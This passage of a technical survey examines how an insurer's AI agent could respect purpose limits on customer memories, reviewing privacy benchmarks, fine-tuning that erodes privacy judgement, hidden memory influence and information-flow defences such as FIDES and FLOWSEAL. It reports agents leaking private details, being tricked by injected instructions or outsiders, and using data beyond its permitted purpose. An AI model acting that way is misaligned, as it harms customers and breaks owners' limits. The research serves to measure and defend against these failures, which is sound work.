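The designs in both of Liu's papers check who will receive the information, not why the agent is using it. Liu describes the later design as covering only the recipient part of contextual integrity. The insurer's main problem is that purpose limitation restricts its own use of M1, and a recipient check doesn't enforce that restriction. The insurer owns the agent, and the owner belongs to every audience. When the agent prices a renewal with nobody else in the conversation, the audience rule therefore lets it use every record, including M1.

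To check why the agent is using a record, the insurer would have to add a purpose label to each record, a purpose for each task, and a second condition:

$$V(C) \subseteq \text{Aud}(m) \quad \text{and} \quad P(C) \subseteq L(m)$$

Here $P(C)$ is the set of purposes the current task serves. For the email that confirms a payment and offers a cruise, the set is {claims, marketing}, so the filter excludes M1.

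If the software can't determine the purpose, it can also use Liu's fallback and set $P(C)$ to every purpose the insurer has. Only records labeled with all of those purposes would then get through, which would exclude all four of the insurer's records.

A trustworthy source is harder to find for $P(C)$ than for $V(C)$. An email service or team chat authenticates its users, but nothing comparable authenticates a purpose. Liu warns that if the system misidentifies a person, the filter will still enforce the resulting wrong decision. A wrong purpose would have the same effect.

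### Who should control recall

*HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of ten benchmarks for agent memory from Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, and Mozilla. It argues that the memory system, rather than the agent doing the task, should govern recall, and it gives three reasons. The first is that information outlives the agent that stored it, and so do duties such as honouring a deletion. The second is that people may connect several agents to one memory, which would then be only as safe as the least careful of them. The third is that an agent told to complete a task will use whatever helps, and the content it reads can manipulate it.

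The last reason applies well to the insurer. M1 would make the renewal price more accurate, so the pricing agent is a poor judge of whether to use it. But the memory system may have little information about the task beyond what the agent provides. Goel and colleagues want the system to consider this information without treating it as decisive, which is easier if the application supplies the purpose separately.

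One governance layer can wrap around any memory system. Its retention policies screen information before storage, and its recall policies act as a post-filter, screening records after a search returns them. Policies can be fixed rules or plain-language instructions to a model.

The main test used a plain-language recall policy. GPT-4o mini checked each retrieved memory and passed on sensitive details only if the task's stated purpose clearly required them and the recipient was appropriate. It wasn't enough for a memory to be on the same topic as the task, and in doubtful cases the model had to withhold the memory. The agent then wrote an email or chat message in each of 729 synthetic tasks. Every stored detail had been marked in advance as suitable or unsuitable to disclose.

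| Memory system | Tasks with a leak | Helpful answers | Helpful and leak-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 33.9% | 33.2% |
| HippoRAG 2, a published system | 71.7% | 94.8% | 26.8% |
| MilaMem, their prototype | 57.6% | 74.9% | 30.9% |
| MilaMem with the recall policy | 31.8% | 70.1% | 46.0% |

The policy nearly halved the share of tasks with a leak and lowered helpfulness by 4.8 percentage points. Answers also included fewer of the details the agent was allowed to share (57.5%, down from 63.1%). This seems a good trade, especially since all five memory systems without a policy produced fewer answers that were both helpful and leak-free than an agent with no memory.

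But the agent still leaked something in nearly a third of tasks. GPT-4o mini is an old, small model, so a newer one might do better. Language models graded the answers, and nobody has checked their grades against human judgements.

The test also measures only what the agent disclosed, so a memory that influenced an answer without appearing in it wouldn't count as a leak. The markings on each detail came from the dataset, not from a user's own rules. Goel and colleagues say a memory system should follow users' recall policies, but mark this as "not covered" by their benchmarks. HEAMS therefore has no score for whether a system obeys an instruction like "use what I tell you about my claim only for the claim."

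### Wrong labels and wrong purposes

Small error rates add up quickly. Suppose 2% of the records that a filter returns have a label that wrongly permits the task, and that these errors are independent. The chance that a retrieval of five records includes at least one is

$$1 - 0.98^5 \approx 0.096$$

or about 10%. Forty such retrievals return 200 records, and the chance of at least one error is

$$1 - 0.98^{200} \approx 0.98$$

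To get this below 5%, the insurer would need an error rate of about one in 3,900.

The errors wouldn't be independent. If all forty retrievals returned the same five records, the chance of a wrongly labelled record reaching the model would stay at 10%, but any such record would reach it forty times. A classifier that mislabelled one sentence about medication would probably mislabel similar ones.

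The 2% also refers to returned records, and the rate among stored records can be misleadingly low. Suppose a store has 100 records that may be used for pricing and 900 that may not. If 2% of the 900 are wrongly marked as allowed for pricing, the filter lets through 18 forbidden records along with the 100 permitted ones, so 15% of its output is forbidden. Five records chosen at random from that output would include a forbidden one more than half the time. Ranking could make this worse, because health records are often closely related to insurance risk.

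The insurer may not be able to detect these errors from poor answers. When Wang and colleagues deliberately corrupted the labels showing whose memory each record was, the filter lost its clear advantage over unfiltered search at an error rate of 20% if the labels were wrongly restrictive. If they were wrongly permissive, it kept that advantage even at 50%, although about a sixth of the content then belonged to the wrong person. The insurer should therefore check a sample of labels directly.

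A wrong task purpose does more damage because it can expose several memories at once. If a classifier labels "Will my claim affect my renewal?" as a question about claims, the filter passes M1, M2 and M3 to the model. With a 2% error rate, the chance of at least one wrong purpose in forty tasks is about 55%.

### Tasks that change midway

A retrieval filter has the same gap as a database label if the customer asks about her claim and then about her renewal. Changing the task purpose affects only the next retrieval, so M1 is still in the context from the claim question.

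Liu's later design checks the exact context for every call to the model, including retries, against the permissions in force when the call begins. A purpose filter could solve the problem the same way. When the task changed to pricing, it would recheck everything in the context and remove M1.

It would also have to remove the parts of the conversation that mention her medication, along with anything the model wrote using M1. If the software can't identify all of these, the insurer can start the quote in a new context containing only the request and the permitted records. The customer may have to repeat a few details, but that is a minor inconvenience compared with paying more because of something she said about a claim.

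### Useful records withheld

A strict filter will sometimes exclude records that would have helped, and Liu accepts this in the audience rule. If Alice and Bob separately tell the agent the same fact, the agent can't mention it when they are together, because neither record has both of them in its audience. Liu prefers this to having the system guess what people already know.

Filtering by purpose may not improve recall as filtering by person or audience did. In Wang and colleagues' test, every record needed for an answer belonged to the right person, so the filter could remove only distractions. Liu counted only evidence that the audience was allowed to see. A purpose filter also removes records that would improve the result, such as M1 in pricing. The loss of helpfulness in HEAMS is a better guide to how much that might worsen results.

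Filters that rely on a model's judgement can also withhold far more than the rules require. HEAMS tested this at the storage stage, with policies such as "do not retain the user's health information". The governance layer blocked 81 facts that a policy prohibited and 164 that it permitted. Nearly two thirds of the mistakes were in the government ID and health categories, which suggests the model was reacting to sensitive topics as well as to the policy.

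The insurer could have the filter notify the agent when it withholds a record, so that the agent could ask the customer for permission. But a notice like "there is a health record from your claim" would reveal part of M1 to the pricing task. One of Liu's lookup functions avoids this by returning "not found" whether a record is forbidden or doesn't exist.

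## How well models judge for themselves which memories fit a task

The insurer could give its agent all four records for every task, without a filter, and rely on the model to use the right ones. Many assistants already work this way. It takes less preparation because nobody has to write labels or classify tasks, and a good model could avoid some of a filter's mistakes. Whenever the agent reopens the claim, the filter passes it M3, the sister's pregnancy. A model that understood the task would ignore M3. It would also use M4, the preference for calls after six, when phoning the customer about her claim, even though M4's label doesn't include claims.

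People seem to judge reuse in a similar way. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), a study of what happens when assistants remember a disability, found that participants accepted reuse of a disclosure if it was relevant to the current task, and more readily if the assistant said where the information came from. A fixed label like "health" can't capture either condition, because neither depends on the category of information. But participants also kept separate accounts and personas to separate the contexts that memory had merged, which suggests they didn't trust the assistant's judgement.

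### How CIMemories measures judgement

In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) tested at Meta how well models judge which personal details fit a task. They generated ten fictional people with an average of 147 details each, across nine areas of life such as health, finance and relationships. Each person has about 45 tasks, such as applying for a bank loan or appealing a denied insurance claim. For each task, the model receives all of that person's details and writes a message to the recipient. The same detail can be essential in one message and inappropriate in another.

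GPT-5 labelled every combination of detail and task ten times as each of three characters from Alan Westin's privacy surveys: a privacy fundamentalist, a pragmatist and someone unconcerned about privacy. Only the combinations on which all three agreed count towards the score. An average task has about 7 details to share and 84 to withhold.

Let $R(y, a)$ be 1 if message $y$ reveals detail $a$, and 0 otherwise. For each detail, $T_a$ is the set of tasks in which the model should withhold it, and $A^-$ is the set of details with at least one such task. If the model writes $n$ messages per task, the violation score is

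$$\text{Violation@}n = \frac{1}{|A^-|} \sum_{a \in A^-} \; \max_{t \in T_a,\; i \le n} R(y_{t,i}, a)$$

This is the share of details that the model reveals at least once where it shouldn't. Completeness is the average share of necessary details that the model includes:

$$\text{Completeness} = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{a \in S_t} R(y_t, a)$$

where $S_t$ is the set of details that task $t$ needs. Both scores are necessary, because a model that reveals nothing has no violations and a model that reveals everything is perfectly complete.

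| Model | Violation@5 | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

GPT-4o had the fewest violations partly because it shared less of everything, including what the tasks needed. But leaking less doesn't always mean sharing less useful information, since GPT-5 leaked less than o3, Llama, Gemini and Mistral while including more of what each task needed.

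The violation score measures the worst case across many messages, so it can make a model look more careless than it is in any one message. An average detail has to stay out of about 26 tasks, or 130 messages at five per task. If every message carried the same independent risk, GPT-5's score of 25.1% would mean that a given message has only about a 0.2% chance of revealing a given forbidden detail. But each task has 84 forbidden details, so roughly one message in six would still reveal at least one.

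### Right subject, wrong details

Violations build up with use. With one message per task, GPT-5's violation score rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. With five messages per task, it rose to 25.1%, because GPT-5 revealed different details in response to the same prompt. The insurer might therefore test a task once, find no leak and get one the next day.

GPT-5 was good at choosing the relevant area of life but much worse at choosing details within it. When it appealed a denied health insurance claim, it included 90% of the health details the appeal needed. Over five attempts, it also revealed 14% of the health details and 11% of the mental health details it should have withheld. In other tasks, models told a university's financial aid office about a higher dose of blood pressure medication and told an emergency room about a withheld $3,500 bonus.

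In the insurer example, a model with this weakness would probably keep M4, the preferred time for phone calls, out of a fraud report because it is obviously irrelevant. But M1, the epilepsy medication, is closely related to the price of travel insurance, so a model that decides by subject would probably let it through.

Mireshghallah and colleagues also varied the number of forbidden details while keeping the necessary ones constant. Violations rose steadily as they added more forbidden details, while completeness stayed about the same. A long-term customer would therefore be at greater risk than a new one. Removing forbidden records before the model sees them should also reduce leaks without making the answers less complete.

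### Results for later models

The models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and the version of *CIMemories* presented at ICLR 2026 reports the same main figures. Companies have since begun to use the benchmark. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026) uses it to compare Meta's own model with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta considered the risk not yet relevant to its assistant, which couldn't send users' information to the wider internet. In July it released a successor to the model that developers can connect to tools, which makes the risk more relevant, but the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) doesn't list contextual privacy among its behaviour tests.

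*PersistBench* tests 18 models, including several from late 2025, for cross-domain leakage, which occurs when a memory from one area of life inappropriately influences an answer about another. Unlike *CIMemories*, it covers answers to the user as well as messages to outsiders, and it measures visible influence rather than the disclosure of a particular fact. A model judge scores each answer from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counts as a failure.

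The median failure rate was 53%, but the models varied widely. GPT-5.2 failed in 4% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 in 18%, Gemini 3 Pro in 59.5% and a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B in 91%. In the hardest combination of subjects, memories about education and formative experiences influenced answers about health 61% of the time. Models sometimes applied the user's characteristics to another person in a similar situation.

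These rates don't describe ordinary use, because the researchers used a search algorithm to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail. People then checked that the results were realistic. A case also counts as a failure if any one of three answers fails, so for the median model, a single answer to one of these difficult questions would fail between 22% and 53% of the time.

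Some models are good at both leaving memories out and using them. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to use a helpful memory in only 2% of cases, compared with 23% for GPT-5.2 and 53% for GPT-4o. Across all 18 models, leakage and failure to use helpful memories were only weakly correlated (−0.38). So a model that uses helpful memories well doesn't seem bound to overshare, though greater capability doesn't automatically solve the problem. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), which tests models including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, describes an "over-personalization tax", in which models that are better at personalising answers can also use a true fact about someone when leaving it out would be more appropriate.

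### Can instructions or a second model help?

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to be careful. Mireshghallah and colleagues tried prompts of varying strictness on GPT-5, the strictest of which allowed only details the task could not be done without. Stricter prompts reduced violations, but mostly because GPT-5 shared less overall rather than choosing better what to share, so completeness fell too.

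*PersistBench* found a similar trade-off with a prompt to ignore memories unless strictly necessary. An automatic optimiser, which repeatedly revised its instructions based on examples of failures, produced a prompt that gave a better balance. Models were instructed to distinguish between memories that were directly relevant, relevant as background and irrelevant, but they still decided for themselves which memories to use.

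The same researchers also compared filtering by similarity with having a second model choose the memories:

| Method | Cross-domain leakage | Failure to use a helpful memory |
|---|---|---|
| All memories in context | 50% | 19–20% |
| Similarity threshold of 0.6 | 0% | 97% |
| Second model selects memories | 31% | 27% |

The threshold stopped the leakage by removing almost everything. The second model's tradeoff was much more sensible, so moving the judgement to a separate step helps. But the second model also makes mistakes, and leakage still occurred in nearly a third of cases.

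### Training a model to judge better, or worse

Training looks more promising than prompting. *It Takes Two* (2026) starts from a definition of ideal behaviour:

$$\pi(\cdot \mid A, D, T) = \pi(\cdot \mid A, T)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's distribution over possible answers, $T$ is the task, $A$ is the information allowed for the task and $D$ is the disallowed information. Adding $D$ to the context should not change the answer, which is noninterference again, applied to a model's memories.

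Training directly towards this equation made the model leave out too much. The researchers instead had the model write explanations of why each allowed detail belonged in an answer and why each forbidden one didn't. They then used two versions of the model as teachers. One saw the reasons for including details, and the other saw the reasons for withholding them. The model being trained saw neither set of reasons and learned to imitate both teachers. In effect, its target was

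$$\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{allow}}^{\lambda} \; \pi_{\text{disallow}}^{1-\lambda}$$

which favours answers that both teachers consider likely. The weight $\lambda$, normally 0.5, sets the balance between usefulness and privacy.

On *CIMemories*, this reduced the violation score of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, from about 26% to under 5% after 48 tasks. On a separate test set similar to the training data, the share of answers that included what the task needed barely fell, from 66% to 64%. This is the best evidence here that a model's judgement can improve without the model simply sharing less of everything. The improvement carried over less well to PrivacyLens, a benchmark of tool-using agents, where leakage fell from 57% to 47%.

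Training can also unintentionally damage a model's judgement. Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Collapse*, fine-tuned models on 3,000 invented conversations with an office assistant. In one version of the conversations, the assistant asked for permission before looking through emails or files from another context. In the other, it decided for itself what was relevant and used it. The assistant completed the tasks equally well in both versions, and neither version contained an explicit privacy violation.

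The models trained on the second version became much worse at judging what to share. Their accuracy on PrivacyLens fell by an average of 70% relative to the original models, so a model that had chosen correctly in 90 cases out of 100 would now do so in about 27. On *CIMemories* the average fall was 15%. Models trained on the version that asked permission lost less than 1.5%, so fine-tuning in itself wasn't the cause. The models had apparently learned to treat any information they could access as information they were allowed to use.

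Ordinary datasets had a smaller effect of the same kind. Training on real customer support conversations reduced PrivacyLens accuracy by 17% to 19% in two models, and conversations about emotional situations reduced it by 20% to 24%. Code that printed its internal variables for debugging had a similar effect. School mathematics problems had almost no effect.

The customer support result matters most for the insurer, which might well fine-tune its agent on old service calls to make it more helpful. The insurer wouldn't have caught the problem with the usual checks, because in the models trained on support and emotional conversations, scores on a test of harmful requests changed by at most 2%, and general knowledge stayed stable or improved. It would have to run a privacy test after each round of fine-tuning.

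Choosing training data more carefully could also repair some of the damage. Removing the 10% of emotional conversations that pushed a model furthest from its privacy-preserving behaviour reduced one model's loss from 24% to 15%. The models in this study were fairly old, the newest being GPT-4.1, so later ones may be less fragile.

### Memories that influence an answer without appearing in it

*CIMemories* counts a violation only when the model explicitly states the whole of a detail. If the insurer's agent quoted €280 instead of €200 because of M1 but never mentioned epilepsy, the benchmark would not count a violation. The customer would still pay €80 more because of something she disclosed to get a claim paid.

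Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, looked for such hidden influence. They took 15 details from one *CIMemories* profile, put random selections of them in Claude Opus 4.6's context, and had it write messages for the benchmark's ordinary tasks. They then trained a small language model to guess from a message whether a particular detail had been in the context. For comparison, they had another model check each message for an explicit mention of the detail.

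The trained classifier detected 63.8% of the details that were present and falsely reported 31.9% of those that weren't, which gives it an advantage of 0.319 over random guessing. The model looking for explicit mentions detected 8.2% and falsely reported 2.4%, an advantage of 0.058. At the same 2.4% false-alarm rate, the classifier detected 14.0% of the details that were present. In one example, it detected a memory that the message never discussed.

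The classifier isn't accurate enough to prove that a particular message used a particular memory. If each detail had been present half the time, it would have been right about 66% of the time. The experiment also covers only one model and one fictional person. But it shows that a message can contain traces of a memory without mentioning it, so passing a disclosure test doesn't prove that the memory had no effect.

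Telling a model to keep something private may even add to the traces. In another experiment, Fairoze and colleagues told models to keep a number secret and then gave them harmless requests, such as listing random numbers. Some models avoided the secret number so consistently that its absence revealed it. A trained decoder guessed about 5% of the digits correctly, worse than chance, when Claude Opus 4.6 had a one-line instruction, but 64% when it had a long, emphatic confidentiality policy. The wording made no such difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro. An agent that avoids a fact can still be affected by it. For example, an agent told never to consider epilepsy might steer a customer away from any mention of medical facilities on a cruise.

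Purpose limitation covers these effects because the law regulates what a controller does with data as well as whom it tells. *Beyond Disclosure* likewise argues that assessing privacy harm requires checking whether a system later used information, or drew inferences from it, in a different context. A faint trace in the wording of an email might not harm the customer, and the insurer needn't treat every such trace as seriously as a higher price. But consulting M1 for pricing is already processing, so even a model that fully met the ideal in *It Takes Two* would solve only the problem of influence. A correct filter prevents both the consultation and the influence because it keeps $D$ out of the context.

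### What the tests can't tell the insurer

The *CIMemories* labels leave out the cases people would be most likely to disagree about. Of the 147 details in an average profile, about 91 have a clear label for a typical task. The other 56, or 38%, don't count towards either score. This is reasonable for a benchmark of obvious mistakes, but the combination of M1 and T2, where the insurer has an arguable case for using M1, would probably go unscored. The high violation rates therefore come from the easier cases.

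A model also played all three people whose agreement determined the labels. Mireshghallah and colleagues relied on earlier findings that models usually agree with people about what is private, or are more cautious. When judging answers, however, models can be less cautious than people. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collected about 1,000 judgements from 87 people, who compared answers that used their personal information with answers that didn't, all to questions they had asked in the past. People sometimes strongly preferred the answer that didn't use it. Models chose the answers that used it substantially more often than the people did. If an insurer had one model check another's use of memory, the checker might therefore approve that use too often.

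*PersistBench* has a better check on its automatic judge. Six people assessed answers from eight models, and their ranking of the models closely matched the judge's. This makes the comparison between models fairly trustworthy, but it is weaker evidence that any particular failure rate is right.

Using invented people also causes problems. *CIMemories* builds each profile from a few life events, such as a divorce or a promotion, and generates details about each event for every area of life. Hannoon and colleagues did not use it for their main experiments because its memories are so interdependent. A real customer's record would have more gaps, and the insurer's agent would know some things about her only from a passing remark.

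The most serious mismatch is that neither benchmark records why the information was collected. *CIMemories* bases its labels on the current task and recipient. *PersistBench* doesn't count the use of a relevant memory as leakage, even if the memory comes from another area of life. M1 is relevant to the price of travel insurance, so a model that used it for the renewal might be credited with using memory helpfully. A model could therefore have zero violations while completely ignoring purpose limits.

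The benchmarks also assume that the assistant works for the person whose memories it holds. Such an assistant has no reason to include her medical history when it writes to her landlord. The insurer's agent, however, works for the insurer, which benefits from a more accurate price, so a model that has learned to be helpful would have a reason to use M1. Nobody has measured how well a model judges which memories to use in that position.

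### Combining rules with judgement

Fixed rules and models tend to fail in different ways. A purpose label is too coarse to distinguish a useful claims record from an irrelevant one, but it produces the same result every time, and the insurer can show a regulator which rule allowed a use. A lawyer can also correct a faulty rule for every customer at once. A model can consider details that the labels don't cover, but GPT-5 produced different results for the same prompt, and a model's written explanation may not give the real reason for its choice.

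One compromise is to have a model screen memories before the main agent sees them. In the *HEAMS* tests, agents leaked 50.8% of the forbidden details when every memory was in context and 16.7% when a memory system screened what they recalled, but with screening they also included far fewer of the permitted details. The screening model would also have to read M1 before it could reject it.

It would be safer to apply the fixed rules first and let the model choose only from what remains:

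$$\mathcal{M}_{\text{used}} = J(\mathcal{M}_p, q), \qquad J(\mathcal{M}_p, q) \subseteq \mathcal{M}_p$$

$\mathcal{M}_p$ is the set of records whose labels permit purpose $p$, and $J$ is the model's selection for request $q$. In T1, the model could drop M3 because the sister's pregnancy has nothing to do with the claim. In T2, it could not retrieve M1, however useful it judged the record to be. The model could then make an answer worse or include something irrelevant by mistake, but it couldn't override the insurer's decision about which purposes are compatible.

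This arrangement is less flexible than letting the model judge which memories to use. The agent couldn't use M4 to time a call about the claim, for example. The insurer could recover some of these uses by letting the model request an exception without seeing the record. Before calling the customer, the agent could ask for her contact preferences, and an employee could decide whether to add "claims" to the label.

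## Summaries, inferences and combined memories

A retrieval filter depends on the labels it reads, and agents keep writing new records from old ones by shortening conversations, merging notes and storing conclusions. These new records are derived records. Suppose the insurer's agent reads M1, the record of the customer's epilepsy medication, and stores the conclusion "higher medical risk than average". The new record mentions neither epilepsy nor medication. Unless it also has M1's label, the filter will pass it to the renewal task (T2), even though it blocks M1.

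### How rewriting loses the limits

A limit written into the text of a memory, such as "Use this only for my claim", often disappears when a model condenses the memory. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews several measurements of this. In one study, merging stored memories preserved a statement but dropped its source's constraints on how the agent could use it in 48 of the 49 combinations of memory system and model tested. In another, tools that shorten an agent's context kept on average only 17% of the constraints users had stated.

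Storing each memory with a label for its source's level of authority eliminated the unauthorised actions caused by the lost constraints in the first study. Authority is different from purpose, but labels should work for both. The insurer should keep the purpose label outside the memory's text, and ordinary software should work out the label of each derived record.

### The intersection rule

Information-flow control is the general method for doing this. Software attaches labels to data, carries them through every computation, and checks them where the data leaves the system. The Microsoft paper *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two documents. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read the other, then only B and C may read a text made from both.

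The same rule works for purposes, as it did for a single note that mixed several facts. If the agent makes record $d$ from records $m_1, \ldots, m_n$, its label is

$$L(d) = \bigcap_{i=1}^{n} L(m_i)$$

so a task may use $d$ only if it could have used every source. Suppose the agent merges M1 with M2, the customer's address:

$$\{\text{claims}, \text{fraud checks}\} \cap \{\text{claims}, \text{renewal pricing}\} = \{\text{claims}\}$$

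The agent can use the merged note to settle her claim. It can't use it to price her renewal, although it could use her address alone for that. If it then adds M4, her preference for calls after six, nothing is left:

$$\{\text{claims}\} \cap \{\text{renewal pricing}, \text{marketing}\} = \varnothing$$

Under the intersection rule, a derived record can never gain a purpose that any of its sources lacks, no matter how many times the agent summarises its own summaries.

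The empty label is also a sign of an earlier mistake. If the filter is working, an agent sees only records that permit the current task's purpose, so any record it merges from them within that task will permit that purpose too. M1 and M4 have no purpose in common, so no task should have had both in its context. They are more likely to be merged by a background job that tidies the whole store overnight, or in a conversation that moved from one task to another.

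The insurer could let the background job merge only records with identical labels. This is safe, but it would merge none of the customer's four records, because each has a different label.

### Over-restriction

Labels that can only lose purposes eventually make a memory useless. Researchers call this label creep. The insurer's four labels permit 7 of the 16 possible combinations of record and purpose, or about 44%. If each record permitted a given purpose with that probability, independently of the others, the chance that a summary of five records still permitted it would be

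$$0.44^5 \approx 0.016$$

or less than 2%. Records from the same claim tend to have similar labels, so real summaries would do better than this, but a broad customer profile could easily end up with no permitted use.

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how much a better arrangement of agents could help. They generated thousands of tasks of up to 20 tool calls, marked some calls as sensitive, and measured the share of calls that introduced sensitive data or ran after the agent had been exposed to it. They kept the sensitive label on an exposed agent for the rest of the task to reflect persistent memory.

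Dividing the work among more agents reduced the problem, as did giving the sensitive tools to particular agents. Routing information through a central agent made it worse. With four sensitive calls out of 20, the central design exposed about five percentage points more of the calls than direct connections did. No arrangement removed the problem completely, and in the designs that benefited most from extra agents, the number of connections to monitor grew roughly with the square of the number of agents. A separate claims agent would help the insurer somewhat, but that agent's own notes would still become more restricted over time.

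### Why language models make exact tracking hard

In ordinary software, a label needs to spread only to outputs that depend on the labeled data. If a line of code joins "Dear" to a customer's name, an analysis of the code can show that the greeting doesn't depend on her medication. But a language model computes each word from its whole context, so anything in the context might have affected any part of the output.

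Costa and colleagues therefore start from a cautious rule, which gives the model's response the combined label of everything in its context:

$$L(\text{output}) = \bigcap_{m \,\in\, \text{context}} L(m)$$

If the agent reads M1 while handling the claim and then writes "the hospital was in Lisbon", the note gets M1's restrictions even if M1 did not influence it. An experiment by Fairoze and colleagues, in which messages contained traces of memories they never mentioned, suggests this caution has some basis, although it looks excessive.

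A more permissive method, which Costa and colleagues credit to Siddiqui and colleagues, identifies the messages that influenced a response and has the model write the response again with only those in its context, so the new version needs only their labels. The insurer's agent could write memories the same way. To record where the hospital was, it would write the note in a fresh context containing only the hospital's address. This takes an extra model call, but the software can then determine exactly what was in the model's context.

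### Keeping restricted data in variables

Costa and colleagues designed FIDES to prevent labels from spreading in the first place. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the current context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can still pass the variable to another tool. The insurer's agent could therefore attach a medical report to a claim file without reading it, and its later notes wouldn't need the report's label.

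Sometimes the agent needs to know what a variable contains. FIDES can then put a question to a second, isolated model and restrict the answer to a fixed format. It ranks formats by how much information they can hold:

$$\text{yes or no} \sqsubseteq \text{choice from a list} \sqsubseteq \text{free text}$$

A policy can let the agent act on a yes-or-no answer while still restricting free text. This controlled release is a deliberate exception to the rule that labels only get stricter.

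Costa and colleagues were mainly concerned with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. A yes-or-no answer is too short to hold such an instruction, but it can still reveal M1 if the question is "Does she take epilepsy medication?" To enforce purpose limits, the insurer would have to approve the questions as well as the format of the answers.

They tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in four simulated settings. The table gives the share of tasks completed with GPT-4o when nobody was attacking the agent:

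| Setting | Ordinary agent, no label checks | Ordinary agent, label checks | FIDES, label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The checks stopped every attack, but they also stopped the ordinary agent from doing much of its work. FIDES recovered some of that lost work in three settings. In the travel setting, hiding data brought little benefit because many tools could run despite the labels, and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. With a stronger reasoning model, o1, FIDES's average advantage over the ordinary agent with checks rose from 8% to 16%, so current models would probably do better.

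This experiment is good evidence that hiding data reduces over-restriction. It is weaker evidence about purpose limits, because it hid data only when the data was untrusted, not when it was confidential, and the experiment didn't use the fixed answer formats.

### A separate model that decides on release

Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, tested release more directly. Their system, FLOWSEAL, protects a personal agent that holds someone's private records and talks to outsiders who may try to trick it. When the agent writes a summary, the software registers a derived record that inherits the restrictions of all its sources. Text $c$ may go to destination $d$ only if

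$$\ell(c) \sqsubseteq \ell(d) \quad \text{or} \quad \text{declassify}(c, d) = \text{SAFE}$$

The first condition holds if the destination's label permits the text. Otherwise a checker, a separate call to a language model, determines whether the condition holds. It receives the protected records and the proposed text but not the conversation, and returns one word. The software runs the checker whenever it is needed, so an outsider can't avoid the check by persuading the agent that a request is harmless.

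Across eight types of attack, FLOWSEAL leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the sensitive items. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, close to the 75.9% achieved by the most useful rival defence. Shim and colleagues also replaced the checker with fixed answers and repeated one of the attacks:

| Checker | Sensitive items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.5% | 72.4% |
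| Always refuses release | 1.3% | 0% |
| Always allows release | 24.9% | 79.4% |

Without release, the labels made the agent useless, partly because every recipient in the test was unknown to the system and the data's owners ignored all requests for permission. Even so, the comparison shows how much depends on the checker. Shim and colleagues prove that protected information can't reach an unauthorised destination unless the checker wrongly approves it. The main weakness is therefore the accuracy of the checker, which sometimes misses paraphrases.

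FLOWSEAL can also withhold records that it should release. In a test where the owners consented to sharing, it shared the records in 32.7% of cases, while four other defences did so in 61% to 86%.

The labels in FLOWSEAL concern who may receive information, but the insurer could use a similar checker before storing a derived record. A note containing only "ring after six" would be simpler to write from M4 alone, which gives it M4's label without any exception. Release is more useful when a record comes from restricted data but no longer contains anything about the customer, such as what the agent learned from her claim about how a hospital itemises its bills. The intersection rule would restrict that lesson to claims and fraud checks, but the insurer can reasonably release it for other work if it contains nothing that could identify her.

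### Recording where a result came from

A label can also be recalculated from a record's history. *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (Sangaraju and Vissa, 2026) gives the example of a finance agent that uses customers' incomes to find 12,400 high-value customers and stores the list. The list contains no incomes, so a memory system that checks only content would give it to a marketing agent that isn't allowed to see incomes.

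Their system attaches a lineage graph to each stored result, recording every table and column that went into it. If $C_i$ is the set of columns used in step $i$ and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of sensitive columns, the sensitive sources of result $a$ are

$$S(a) = \Big(\bigcup_i C_i\Big) \cap \mathcal{S}$$

Department $d$ receives the result only if $S(a) \subseteq P(d)$, where $P(d)$ is the set of columns it may use. This is equivalent to the intersection rule, because combining the sources' restrictions leaves only the permissions they share. If the check fails, the department gets an older result that passes, or a new one calculated from permitted data.

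In simulations, a shared memory without the check gave departments results they shouldn't have had 18.8% of the time with one database design and 25.5% with another. With the check and complete lineage, the design guarantees that nothing leaks. The share of requests the memory could answer without a new calculation fell from 95.8% to about 82%. This loss is modest, and much smaller than the loss from label checks in AgentDojo, because a database can usually recalculate a refused result.

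An incomplete history weakens the check. When the system recorded only half the columns used in each step, the leak rate in the first design was 16.3%, nearly as high as with no check. Reaching zero required recording 75% of the columns in one design and 90% in the other. Software can extract most column names from the text of a database query, though it may miss columns hidden behind stored procedures. A model's summary has no query to analyse, so the agent's software would have to record everything that was in the model's context when it wrote the summary.

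Lineage also fails if a derived value enters the system without its history. For example, a medical risk score of 7 copied from another program looks like an ordinary number. Sangaraju and Vissa consider this the most important gap in their design. They recommend treating a result as maximally sensitive when the software can't establish its lineage, which is safer but adds to over-restriction.

*MemLineage* (2026) tracks the lineage of an agent's memories across sessions, including text a model wrote from other memories. It stopped every attack in three test workloads and added less than a millisecond per operation. But its labels, like SAFE-Mem's, concern trust, not purpose, so M1 would pass.

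### Purpose limits across a company

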